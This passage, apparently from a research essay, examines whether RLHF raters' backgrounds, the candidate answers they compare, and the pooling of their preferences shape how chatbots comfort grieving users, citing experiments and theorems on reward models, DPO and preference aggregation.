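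None of this shows that keeping raters' disagreement serves minorities better. Most people want less toxicity, so a method can reduce it without favoring anyone's values. But people who disagree with the majority about what is comforting may want a different kind of reply, and Ali and colleagues didn't test how to combine ratings in that case.

### When people or published principles do the judging

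*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used human judges to test a more ambitious version of the idea, in which each person gets a model trained on their own ratings. It invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had scored replies for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model, without knowing which was which, about the kinds of topics used for PRISM and about their emotional wellbeing. The first was Meta's standard version, and the second was given a description of the participant in its instructions. The third was trained further on all the PRISM participants' ratings, and the fourth had the same training plus a short code for each person, learned from that person's ratings.

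Participants preferred both further-trained models to the other two, but the personal model did only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings. This counts against the idea that people need raters like themselves. If people's tastes differed greatly and their ratings captured those differences, the personal model should have done much better.

The result is not decisive, because the personal model had little to learn from. PRISM contains about 45 ratings per person, all for very short replies, and its original topics didn't include emotional wellbeing. The model trained on everyone's ratings could also adapt to users, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, it can learn which replies people like for each kind of prompt. For example, it might answer a message about a funeral in the style that people who write about funerals prefer.

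The success of training on everybody's ratings also doesn't prove that diverse raters help, because the study did not include a model trained on the same number of ratings from a narrow group. The training also made the models wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, and training on ratings from a single country might have produced the same traits.

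Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared Llama models trained on the ratings of the whole PRISM pool with Llama models trained on the ratings of a panel of 145 PRISM participants. They chose the panel by sortition, the lottery used to select members of citizens' assemblies, so that it matched the US population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They ranked the models by how well each followed 75 principles that a separate, representative group of Americans had helped to write.

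The model trained on the panel's ratings ranked above the model trained on the whole pool, despite learning from far fewer people, and its advantage grew with model size. A model trained on all the ratings, with more weight on people the lottery was more likely to pick, also beat the unweighted version. These results are the best evidence that raters can move a model towards the values of a population they resemble.

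The study still falls short of what premise 3 requires. Its principles are general rules for an AI rather than standards for comfort. It also had only one target population, so the panel may just have been a better source of training data. That would be the case if the panel's model had also been better at following principles written by, say, Filipinos. Some panel members lived outside the United States.

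Training a model for a particular country can also fail to improve its fit with people from that country. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models for Germany improved their match with demographic subgroups in 42.5 percent of comparisons and worsened it in 49.7 percent. The figures for Mexico were 40.8 and 48.5 percent. Even among Germans, German fine-tuning helped in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and Mexican fine-tuning helped in the same number among Mexicans.

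### Audits of existing reward models

Developers rarely publish enough about their raters for anyone to repeat such experiments on commercial models. Researchers can, however, check whose views open reward models score more highly.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven reward models questions from American opinion surveys and had them score every possible answer. It used a formula to convert the scores into shares, so that scores of 1 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" become 62 and 38 percent. It then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups, and did the same with data from PRISM.

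The fit varied much more between reward models than between groups. On the PRISM data, the seven models' match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Still, the models mostly matched the same groups best. The correlation between their rankings of groups was 0.67 overall and as high as 0.91 for income, but only 0.30 for ethnicity.

The reward models best matched Southerners and people with less formal education. This counts against the simplest form of premise 3, since the raters in developers' published tables were unusually well educated. The result may be partly an artifact, because a reward model that scores all the answers similarly produces nearly equal shares, which best match the groups that are most evenly divided. That would also explain why people with extreme political views were among the worst matched. The reward models date from 2023, and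 the questions are about opinions, not comfort.

Elle told the models to answer as a member of a given group, or gave them a description of one, and found that this had very small effects. The models usually matched the group better without these prompts.

Mire and colleagues tested how well 17 reward models handle African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They used software to translate prompts and replies into it, then checked whether the models still favored the reply marked as better. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. This bias could affect people seeking support, because a chatbot trained with such a reward model would learn from slightly less reliable scores when users write in African American Language.

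It is less clear which variety the models score higher. All 17 scored the original mainstream text above its machine translation into African American Language, but native speakers had found the translations only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people, nine models scored the African American Language version significantly higher and only six scored the mainstream version higher. The audit also can't show that raters' backgrounds are responsible, because little is known about who rated the training data.

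*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained on identical preference data still differed in their values if they were built on different base models. Auditors who find that a reward model leans towards one group therefore need further evidence to attribute the lean to its raters.

### How well demographics predict a rating

A more basic objection is that a person's demographics reveal very little about how they will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to predict individual ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American raters had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 on the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a number that identified the rater.

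For raters the model had seen in training, demographics improved predictions somewhat, but each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number made no real difference. For new raters, demographics were almost useless. The researchers traced the earlier improvement to raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data. Their demographic description identified them as individuals, so the model had learned their personal habits rather than anything about their group.

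Other research is mostly consistent with this. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variation in whether people labeled tweets sexist to the tweets themselves, which leaves 8 percent for demographics and everything else. Even so, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which demographics predicted ratings better than raters' ID numbers did. Their own study had no raters from outside the United States and no task that involved comforting anyone.

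Raters within each group in the experiment by Ali and colleagues disagreed just as much. Their agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.35 among White raters, 0.44 among Black raters, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives and 0.38 among both women and men. The researchers didn't publish the figures for emotional awareness, but it seems unlikely that people agree more about that than about insults and threats. A model trained on Black raters' values, for example, is therefore trained on the average ratings of people who often disagree.

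This objection defeats some uses of demographics but not premise 3, because demographics can be nearly useless for predicting individuals' choices and still matter for training. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another prefer a somber reply to a cheerful one. Someone who knew a rater's group could guess that person's choice correctly only 55 percent of the time. But a reward model trained on thousands of choices from the first group would score the somber reply higher than the cheerful one, and a model trained on the second group would score it lower. Personal quirks largely cancel out in a large pool of ratings, while a small difference that the group shares does not.

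The objection does limit what developers can achieve by recruiting raters on demographics alone. In that example, 45 percent of the first group would dislike the reply their own raters taught the model to favor. Marta and her sister Ines would match on almost every demographic measure, yet they want opposite replies. Developers would learn more by asking raters what they want to hear when someone dies.

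Premise 3 is therefore partly right. Raters' backgrounds probably change a model's emotional choices, although the one experiment that measured this found modest effects and used small models, few raters and prompts unrelated to comfort. No study has yet shown that training a model on a group's ratings makes its comfort fit that group better. The work on American principles makes this plausible, but the small advantage of personal models in PRISM-X suggests the benefit may be slight.

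## Why it matters what raters are shown, and at which stage of training

A developer might hire raters of every age, faith and nationality and find that its chatbot still comforts people much as it did before. Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and those answers may not differ in the way a particular rater cares about. Raters also come late in training, when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers may already have settled much of what the model tends to say.

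### Choosing among answers that are all alike

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Marta's, in which a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. To learn which kind users prefer, the developer has a model write several replies and asks raters to pick one. If the model writes only secular replies, a devout rater will pick the secular reply she likes best, and the developer won't learn from her choice that she wanted a religious one.

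Hiring more devout raters wouldn't help a reward model learn how much they value religious content if none of the replies they compare has any. Suppose the model scores each reply as *a* × warmth + *b* × religious content, and training estimates *a* and *b* from raters' choices. The chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends on the difference between the two replies' scores. If neither reply has religious content, the *b* term is zero for both, so *b* doesn't affect the difference. The choices then fit equally well whether *b* is large, zero or negative, and collecting more of them wouldn't narrow it down.

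To see how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, put together 60 everyday prompts, from requests for travel tips to "Help me talk to my mom." The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 prompts, participants read four short answers and picked their favorite. Three of the answers expressed different values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

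About 70 percent of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. In all five countries, people were spread widely over both scales, and the spread looked much the same.

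Zhang and colleagues had the 21 models answer the same prompts, then used GPT-4o to place each answer on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. In English, nearly all the models clustered towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41 percent of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

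When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, the usual number in preference data, on average only 15 percent of the sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30 percent included one that expressed survival values. A rater with traditional views would therefore usually have had no answer that reflected those views.

The figure of 41 percent probably makes the models look less popular than they are. Participants picked Llama's default answer 61 percent of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Random picking would give 25 percent. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the default tended to duplicate one end of a scale. By a rough count, that leaves an American participant with three choices per scale, so some of the spread between people must be chance. But people still disagree when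 the default choices are included. They lean towards self-expression but remain evenly divided between traditional and secular-rational values.

The similarity between countries weakens the claim that raters' nationality matters. On these prompts, a developer who added Brazilians and Indians to a representative American pool would have gained little variety in values, because Americans already disagreed about as much among themselves. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries were similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The contrast between German and American sympathy cards suggests that countries may differ more on condolence.

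### Asking for answers that differ

One natural remedy is to collect answers from many models, as the PRISM dataset did with 21. Zhang and colleagues tested this under conditions that gave raters the best possible chance of changing a model. They took PRISM's opening prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answer in each set of four that best expressed a given value. For traditional values, this simulates a pool of raters who are all traditionalists and choose only on that basis.

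They used four methods to train two Llama models on these choices, and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained or the original model's answers better expressed the value. A result of 50 percent means training changed nothing. The table gives the results for the larger Llama, trained with SFT followed by DPO.

| Value the simulated raters wanted | Answers from one model | Answers from 21 models | One model asked for different answers |
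|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Even a unanimous pool of traditionalists barely moved the model when they chose among ordinary answers, and using 21 models instead of one hardly helped. Ordinary answers did move the model somewhat towards survival and self-expression, but most of the gain came from the answers in the last column.

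Using more models doesn't give raters a wider range of answers, because the models share the same tendencies. If each answer has a 4 percent chance of being traditional, a set of four has a 15 percent chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one traditional answer. The chance is about the same if the four come from different models that each give traditional answers about 4 percent of the time. Raising it to 60 percent would take about 23 answers per prompt, far more than a rater can sensibly compare.

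The method behind the last column avoids this by having one model write all four answers together, after the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The researchers call it negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes others of the same kind less likely in that set. The method raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction mentions neither. The models evidently could write such answers but usually didn't by default.

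The difference also shows in the answers' emotional tone. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four independent answers all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested that the user might need human connection, one offered to talk through the task, one proposed just five minutes of work, and one called slowing down valuable in itself. Only the second set would let a rater show a preference for a gentle push.

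These experiments show that a model can learn a preference when the candidate answers differ, but GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results. No devout person rated the replies. A model's idea of a traditional answer may also be a caricature, and a religious mourner might prefer a good secular reply to a clumsy prayer. Asking for answers that reflect diverse values also doesn't guarantee that they will comfort people in different ways. To learn how Marta's and Ines's preferences differ, a developer would have to request replies that vary in how much they dwell on the sadness.

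Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose among four answers each turn. Three of the answers in the opening turn were deliberately different and the fourth was Llama's default, while in later turns all four were deliberately different. At least ten people rated the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree. Raters explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of the comparisons.

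The dataset is less useful for studying grief than you might expect from its size. Raters could start conversations about family or religion, but the researchers told the model that generated the shared prompts to avoid mental and emotional health, so the prompts that many people rated are unlikely to include a bereavement. The raters were also younger and better educated than the researchers had intended. Only 12 percent of the Americans and 4 percent of the Indians were 55 or over, partly because older people had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. About 77 percent of the Americans had at least a post-secondary degree. The published tables don't cover religion. The researchers provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

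### What SFT settles before preference training

Varied answers may still have little effect if the model's values are already fixed. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring models' values repeatedly during training. The study used 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The study defined the model's values on a topic as the averages of these probabilities.

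Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 is a drift magnitude of 0.3. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability nears its highest or lowest point.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' values early, and sometimes substantially. The researchers trained small Llama and Qwen models on either WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written examples of following instructions. With WildChat, the probability that the smaller Llama would answer neutrally on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. With Alpaca, neutrality hardly changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets, as about 72 percent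 of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

Nobody designed either dataset to teach a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its answers. A style of consoling people could pass from an old model to a new one in the same way, without any rater preferring it. This is a practical concern because Chalkidis found that models were writing most of the training data for some recent systems.

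Preference training then changed the models less. The researchers used UltraFeedback, which consists of AI-generated ratings, and HH-RLHF, the comparisons Anthropic collected from its raters in 2022. They trained with DPO, a variant of it called SimPO, and PPO, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They conclude that preference training caused "minimal to no" drift, but their table includes some larger shifts. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, which is more than training on Alpaca had changed the smaller Llama's answers on immigration. Most of the other shifts were smaller, and none of those on abortion exceeded 0.13.

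The likely reason is the same lack of contrast that Zhang and colleagues found. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took much the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. A rater who strongly opposes immigration can't make a model oppose it by choosing the clearer of two neutral answers.

To test the effect of a large contrast, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against a position. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When they instead marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because SFT had left opposing answers unlikely. PPO changed almost nothing in either direction because it penalizes a model for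 moving away from its starting point. Weakening that penalty let the model move further, so raters' influence depends partly on a technical setting they never see.

The models in these experiments were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), but Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence of a similar pattern in the safety behavior of Google's commercial models.

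### Whether emotional tone behaves like political stance

Neither study measured emotional values, so the results might not apply to them. Bhatia and colleagues found that preferred and rejected answers differ in tone. Tone matters a great deal in a reply to a mourner, though it hardly matters for a stance on immigration. Ordinary preference data may teach a model quite a lot about whether to sound brisk or tender, but little about whether to offer a prayer.

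Recent work on models' emotional tone gives some support to this. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) studied what models write when users keep telling them that their answers are wrong. Google's Gemma often responded with despair and self-reproach. To find out where this came from, the researchers compared pretrained-only models with finished models, which had also had post-training (SFT, preference training and anything else that follows pretraining). They gave each model the beginning of a reply and let it continue.

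The pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the models continued a neutral opening, 6 percent of the post-trained Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2 percent for the pretrained Gemma and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. The researchers couldn't tell which part of each developer's post-training caused the change.

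Soligo and colleagues then made Gemma calmer with only 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles. Each pair matched a frustrated answer with a calm answer to the same puzzle, and they trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The share of highly frustrated answers fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, even on questions unrelated to puzzles. SFT on 650 calm answers didn't reduce the share.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened with political stances, but the two studies are compatible. Bhatia and colleagues applied SFT to models fresh from pretraining, whereas Soligo and colleagues applied a small amount of it to a finished model. Soligo and colleagues also gave DPO a strong contrast, as in the experiment with answers for and against a position, and found that a few hundred high-contrast pairs can change a model's emotional tone across topics. Raters could presumably cause a similar change if they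 saw such pairs and agreed about them. But nearly everyone would prefer less of the emotion in this study, the model's apparent distress at its own failures, while people are much more divided about how sad a condolence should be.

*VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026) comes closer to that question by training models towards a chosen emotional tone, such as "mildly downcast but calm," defined by a level of pleasantness and a level of arousal. An automatic scorer measures how far each sampled reply is from the target, and the method keeps only pairs whose distances differ by more than a set margin. Ordinary DPO on those pairs brought a small Llama model's replies 33 percent closer to the target than instructing the model did. With suitable pairs, a developer could therefore use DPO to give a chatbot the more somber tone that some German mourners might like, without necessarily needing German raters.

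The most detailed evidence about a commercial model comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each emotion. Amplifying a pattern changed the model's replies, so the patterns influence its behavior. The researchers then compared the patterns' strength before and after post-training, measured just before the model begins its reply.

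Much of the emotional structure came from pretraining. The correlation between the pretrained and finished versions was 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training strengthened patterns such as brooding, reflective, gloomy and sad, and weakened playful, exuberant, enthusiastic and spiteful. When a user boasted of having dropped other people for the chatbot, the pretrained version began by saying it was honored, while the finished version expressed concern immediately. In this model, at least, post-training did not produce the relentless optimism that He and colleagues noticed in chatbots from 2023.

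The change was also similar across neutral and difficult prompts, with shifts correlated at 0.90, so post-training seems to have made the model more subdued in general instead of giving it a separate manner for people in distress. That fits with a chatbot that treats everyone alike. But the comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show that raters caused the change. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training against flattery and hostility may be responsible, which would make the new manner largely the developer's choice.

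Post-training may change which emotions a model expresses more than how it represents them. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared tuned and untuned models of three sizes. On average, tuning changed the match between the models' main internal dimensions of emotion and ratings of pleasantness and arousal by less than 0.1, and neither change was statistically significant.

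Developers' training can also make models diverge on when to follow custom. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a local norm conflicts with what someone wants, such as a guest in India who wants to start eating before the host. Instruction tuning made Llama much more likely to favor the person's preference and Qwen slightly more so, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to favor the norm. If the same tendencies extend to mourning, a woman who dreads a traditional wake would get different advice from different chatbots. The study doesn't separate SFT from preference training either, so the difference could come from example answers, ratings or both.

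### What remains of premise 3

According to these findings, whether raters' backgrounds change a model's emotional choices (premise 3) depends on what the raters see. Their preferences can shape a model only where the answers they see differ, and only as far as the training method lets the model change. In ordinary preference data, raters probably have more influence over how warm, brisk or calm a chatbot sounds than over whether it mentions God or gives practical help. The evidence for their influence on tone is indirect, because researchers or automatic scorers chose the pairs of answers in the experiments that changed tone.

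This also affects how to read the earlier experiments on raters. Ali and colleagues found differences between models trained on different groups' ratings, but their raters judged deliberately varied replies, and the differences might have been smaller with a chatbot's usual answers. Conversely, personal models may have done only slightly better in PRISM-X because they learned from PRISM's answers, which gave people few chances to show how their values differed. Neither result shows how much raters' backgrounds would matter if the answers varied in ways mourners care about.

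Unrepresentative raters may therefore not be the main cause of a misfit, and replacing them might not fix it. If a devout mourner became a rater, her preferences would count only if the developer included a good religious reply among the answers she compares, and probably also among the example answers the model imitates earlier in training.

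## How pooling preferences can override a minority

A developer could recruit raters who match the population exactly, show them good replies of every kind, and still end up with a chatbot that comforts a minority badly. Preference training usually pools raters' choices into one training signal. A reward model trained on that signal gives each reply a single score, regardless of who will read it.

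### From 62 percent of choices to 99 percent of replies

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the rewards (scores) of two replies, r(A) and r(B), to the chance that a rater picks A:

chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

If the two rewards are equal, the chance that a rater picks A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 percent if it is higher by 2. Training runs the formula in reverse, so if raters pick A with frequency p, the fitted reward gap is ln[p / (1 − p)].

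Suppose mourners fall into two groups. The larger group, 70 percent of the population, prefers an upbeat reply to a somber one 80 percent of the time. The other 30 percent prefers the upbeat reply only 20 percent of the time. If the raters have the same 70–30 split, they pick the upbeat reply in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent of comparisons, and the reward gap between the two replies is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.

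So far the reward model has recorded the disagreement accurately, since a gap of 0.49 means a 62–38 split. The minority loses out in the next stage, when the chatbot learns to earn high rewards while paying a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If training fully succeeds, the balance between the two replies becomes:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(reward gap / penalty weight)

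If the chatbot starts evenly split between the two replies and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds of it giving the upbeat reply are e^4.9, or about 134 to 1, which means it gives that reply about 99 percent of the time. Mourners would almost never see the somber reply, even though it won 38 percent of the comparisons. In theory, DPO produces the same result.

The result depends heavily on the penalty weight and on how the chatbot behaved before preference training. With a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot would give the upbeat reply 62 percent of the time, matching the raters. With a weight of 0.1, a chatbot that gave the upbeat reply only 1 percent of the time before preference training would end up giving it about 57 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore either preserve or suppress a minority's preferred reply.

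Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, describe the extreme case, in which one group is barely larger than the other and there is no penalty. RLHF then gives the larger group's reply every time. So does Nash learning, an alternative that looks for the mix of replies that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. If a few raters changed their minds, that could reverse the chatbot's manner for everyone.

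### Missing raters or pooling

The same arithmetic shows how much it matters who the raters are. The table changes only the mix of raters and keeps each group's preferences, the even start and the penalty weight of 0.1 the same.

| Raters from group 1 / group 2 | Choices for the upbeat reply | Reward gap | Upbeat replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 77% | 1.21 | over 99.9% |
| 70 / 30 | 62% | 0.49 | 99% |
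| 50 / 50 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40 / 60 | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |

Leaving raters out does the most damage when it changes which reply wins. If the population is 70 percent group 1 and 30 percent group 2, replacing a 95–5 pool with a representative one does almost nothing for group 2, because mourners get the same reply as before. But if group 2 is 60 percent of the population, a pool that is 70 percent group 1 would make the chatbot upbeat 99 percent of the time, while a representative pool would make it somber 92 percent of the time.

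A developer that records which group each rater belongs to can look for the cause by weighting the ratings to match the population and retraining the chatbot. If the chatbot switches to the somber reply, the cause was an unrepresentative set of raters. If it doesn't switch, but group 2's own ratings favor the somber reply, the cause is pooling. If group 2's ratings also favor the upbeat reply, the developer should look for another cause, such as whether raters saw a somber reply worth choosing. Weighting can't help if none of the raters are from group 2.

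In an experiment in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different tastes. The researchers trained one reward model on all the choices and tested how often it predicted each group's choices correctly. With equal groups, it was right about the second group 70 percent of the time. When the first group was twice as large, that fell to 49 percent, slightly worse than guessing. At ten to one it was 42 percent, so most of the drop had already occurred at two to one. Real raters would probably be less consistent than GPT-4 following instructions, so accuracy might drop less suddenly.

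### When the minority cares more

In the first example, the upbeat reply suits more people, but it can still be the worse choice if the people it doesn't suit mind much more. Suppose 70 percent of mourners gain 1 unit of wellbeing from getting the upbeat reply instead of the somber one, while 30 percent lose 5 units, perhaps because cheerfulness feels like an insult to the dead. The average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5, a loss of 0.8 units, so a developer who wanted to do the most good would choose the somber reply.

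If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these gains and losses as the reward gaps, members of the majority pick the upbeat reply 73.1 percent of the time and members of the minority 0.7 percent of the time. The pooled rate is 51.4 percent, so the upbeat reply still wins. With the penalty weight of 0.1, the chatbot would give that reply about 63 percent of the time. With a weight of 0.01, it would do so more than 99 percent of the time.

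The minority's loss is five times the majority's gain, but the minority's choices are only about twice as far from an even split (49 percentage points compared with 23). Someone who mildly dislikes a reply will already reject it most of the time, and someone who hates it can only reject it every time.

Collecting scores instead of choices would help with this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a model trained to predict numerical ratings directly will settle on the average rating, which in this example favors the somber reply. PRISM's sliders collect such ratings. But people use rating scales differently, and a rater who wants more influence can exaggerate. The researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the first example, where everyone feels equally strongly, scores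 would leave the minority just as badly off.

### What the theorems establish

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model. If the reward model is given only the message and the reply, a rater's faith is hidden context, and so is her father's death last year. In their example, most users of a college-advice chatbot are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, and the few users who need them lose a great deal.

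Their main theorem is that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn evenly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score.

Because Borda counting differs from majority rule, pooling can also favor a minority. Suppose 60 percent of raters like an upbeat reply best, a somber one next and a prayer least, while 40 percent like the somber reply best, then the prayer, then the upbeat one. The upbeat reply wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. The somber reply wins 40 percent against the upbeat one but all of its comparisons with the prayer, an average of 70 percent. It therefore gets the highest reward, even though most raters prefer the upbeat reply. If the developer had left out the prayer,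 the upbeat reply would have won. Which group pooling favors may thus depend on a candidate answer that hardly anybody wants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the context stays hidden, no method can always rank replies correctly by average benefit, no matter how many comparisons it has. But the reward model normally gets the order right if individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every reply, and independently from one reply to another. Condolences probably don't meet that condition, because people are likely to differ much more about a prayer than about "I'm so sorry for your loss."

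Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a chatbot trained on a single reward must fall short of the best chatbot for a group with distinctive preferences by at least some minimum. They assume that a reply's reward is a weighted sum of its measurable features and that training includes the usual penalty. The minimum is proportional to how distinctive the group is, multiplied by one minus its share of the raters. The second factor is 0.95 for a group with 5 percent of the raters and 0.7 for one with 30 percent, so raising a group from 5 percent to its proper 30 percent would reduce the minimum by only about a quarter. The researchers call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't show that the shortfall is large. Populations differ only modestly in many emotional values, and for groups with similar preferences the minimum may be too small to notice.

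How much average satisfaction can pooling cost? *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) answers with a measure called distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. The researchers assume that each person's satisfaction with a reply lies between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with satisfaction multiplied by a number s. The larger s is, the more reliably people pick what they like. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

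(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

even with unlimited people. For s = 5, where someone with the strongest possible preference follows it 99.3 percent of the time, this comes to about 2.5. In the worst case, then, even the best method delivers only about 39 percent of the satisfaction that was possible.

A small minority with strong preferences produces this worst case. Suppose a fifth of mourners get a satisfaction of 1 from a prayer and 0 from any other reply, while the other four-fifths get 0 from a prayer and 0.1 from any other reply. With s = 5, the prayer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. It therefore looks no better than the other replies in the data, although its average satisfaction is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

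Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF and DPO do worse, with a distortion of at least about s when s is large. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make their distortion far worse if raters mostly compare replies that the chatbot rarely gives, because the reward model then learns little about the replies the chatbot usually chooses between. These are worst cases, though. Because Gölz and colleagues measure the average over everyone, even a method with no distortion would override a minority whenever the majority gained more in total than the minority lost.

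These theorems don't establish how often such cases arise when people seek comfort. In the nearest experiment, *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün trained a Llama model with DPO on the pooled preferences of 5,000 simulated Americans facing everyday troubles. A language model then rated how well the replies suited each simulated person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised scores for replies about relationships by 0.075 less than for replies about money and work. Simulated people with more education gained slightly more, but the effect was about 0.001 per step of education and reached statistical significance only because the sample was large. No real people took part, and the study had no model trained without pooling for comparison, so it can't show that pooling caused either gap.

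### Other ways to combine preferences

The table compares several remedies for the first example, in which both groups feel equally strongly. Each figure is the chance that a person gets the reply they prefer, assuming that tastes are stable, so 20 percent of each group really do prefer what the other group usually prefers.

| How the chatbot chooses | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
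| Pooled training (upbeat 99% of the time) | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Matching the spread of preferences (upbeat 62% of the time) | 57% | 43% | 53% |
| Protecting the worst-off group (upbeat 50% of the time) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A different reply for each group | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect personalization | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The remedies that give everyone the same mix of replies hurt group 1 more in total than they help group 2. Only remedies that use information about the person can help one group without hurting the other.

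A chatbot may have a user's settings, instructions and remembered conversations, and a reward model or chatbot can take these into account. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per person and aims to serve every group on a list well, even if the groups overlap. The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They converted each person's ratings into a single comparison for training, and used the ratings of people left out of training to measure satisfaction. The groups were everyone together and subgroups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

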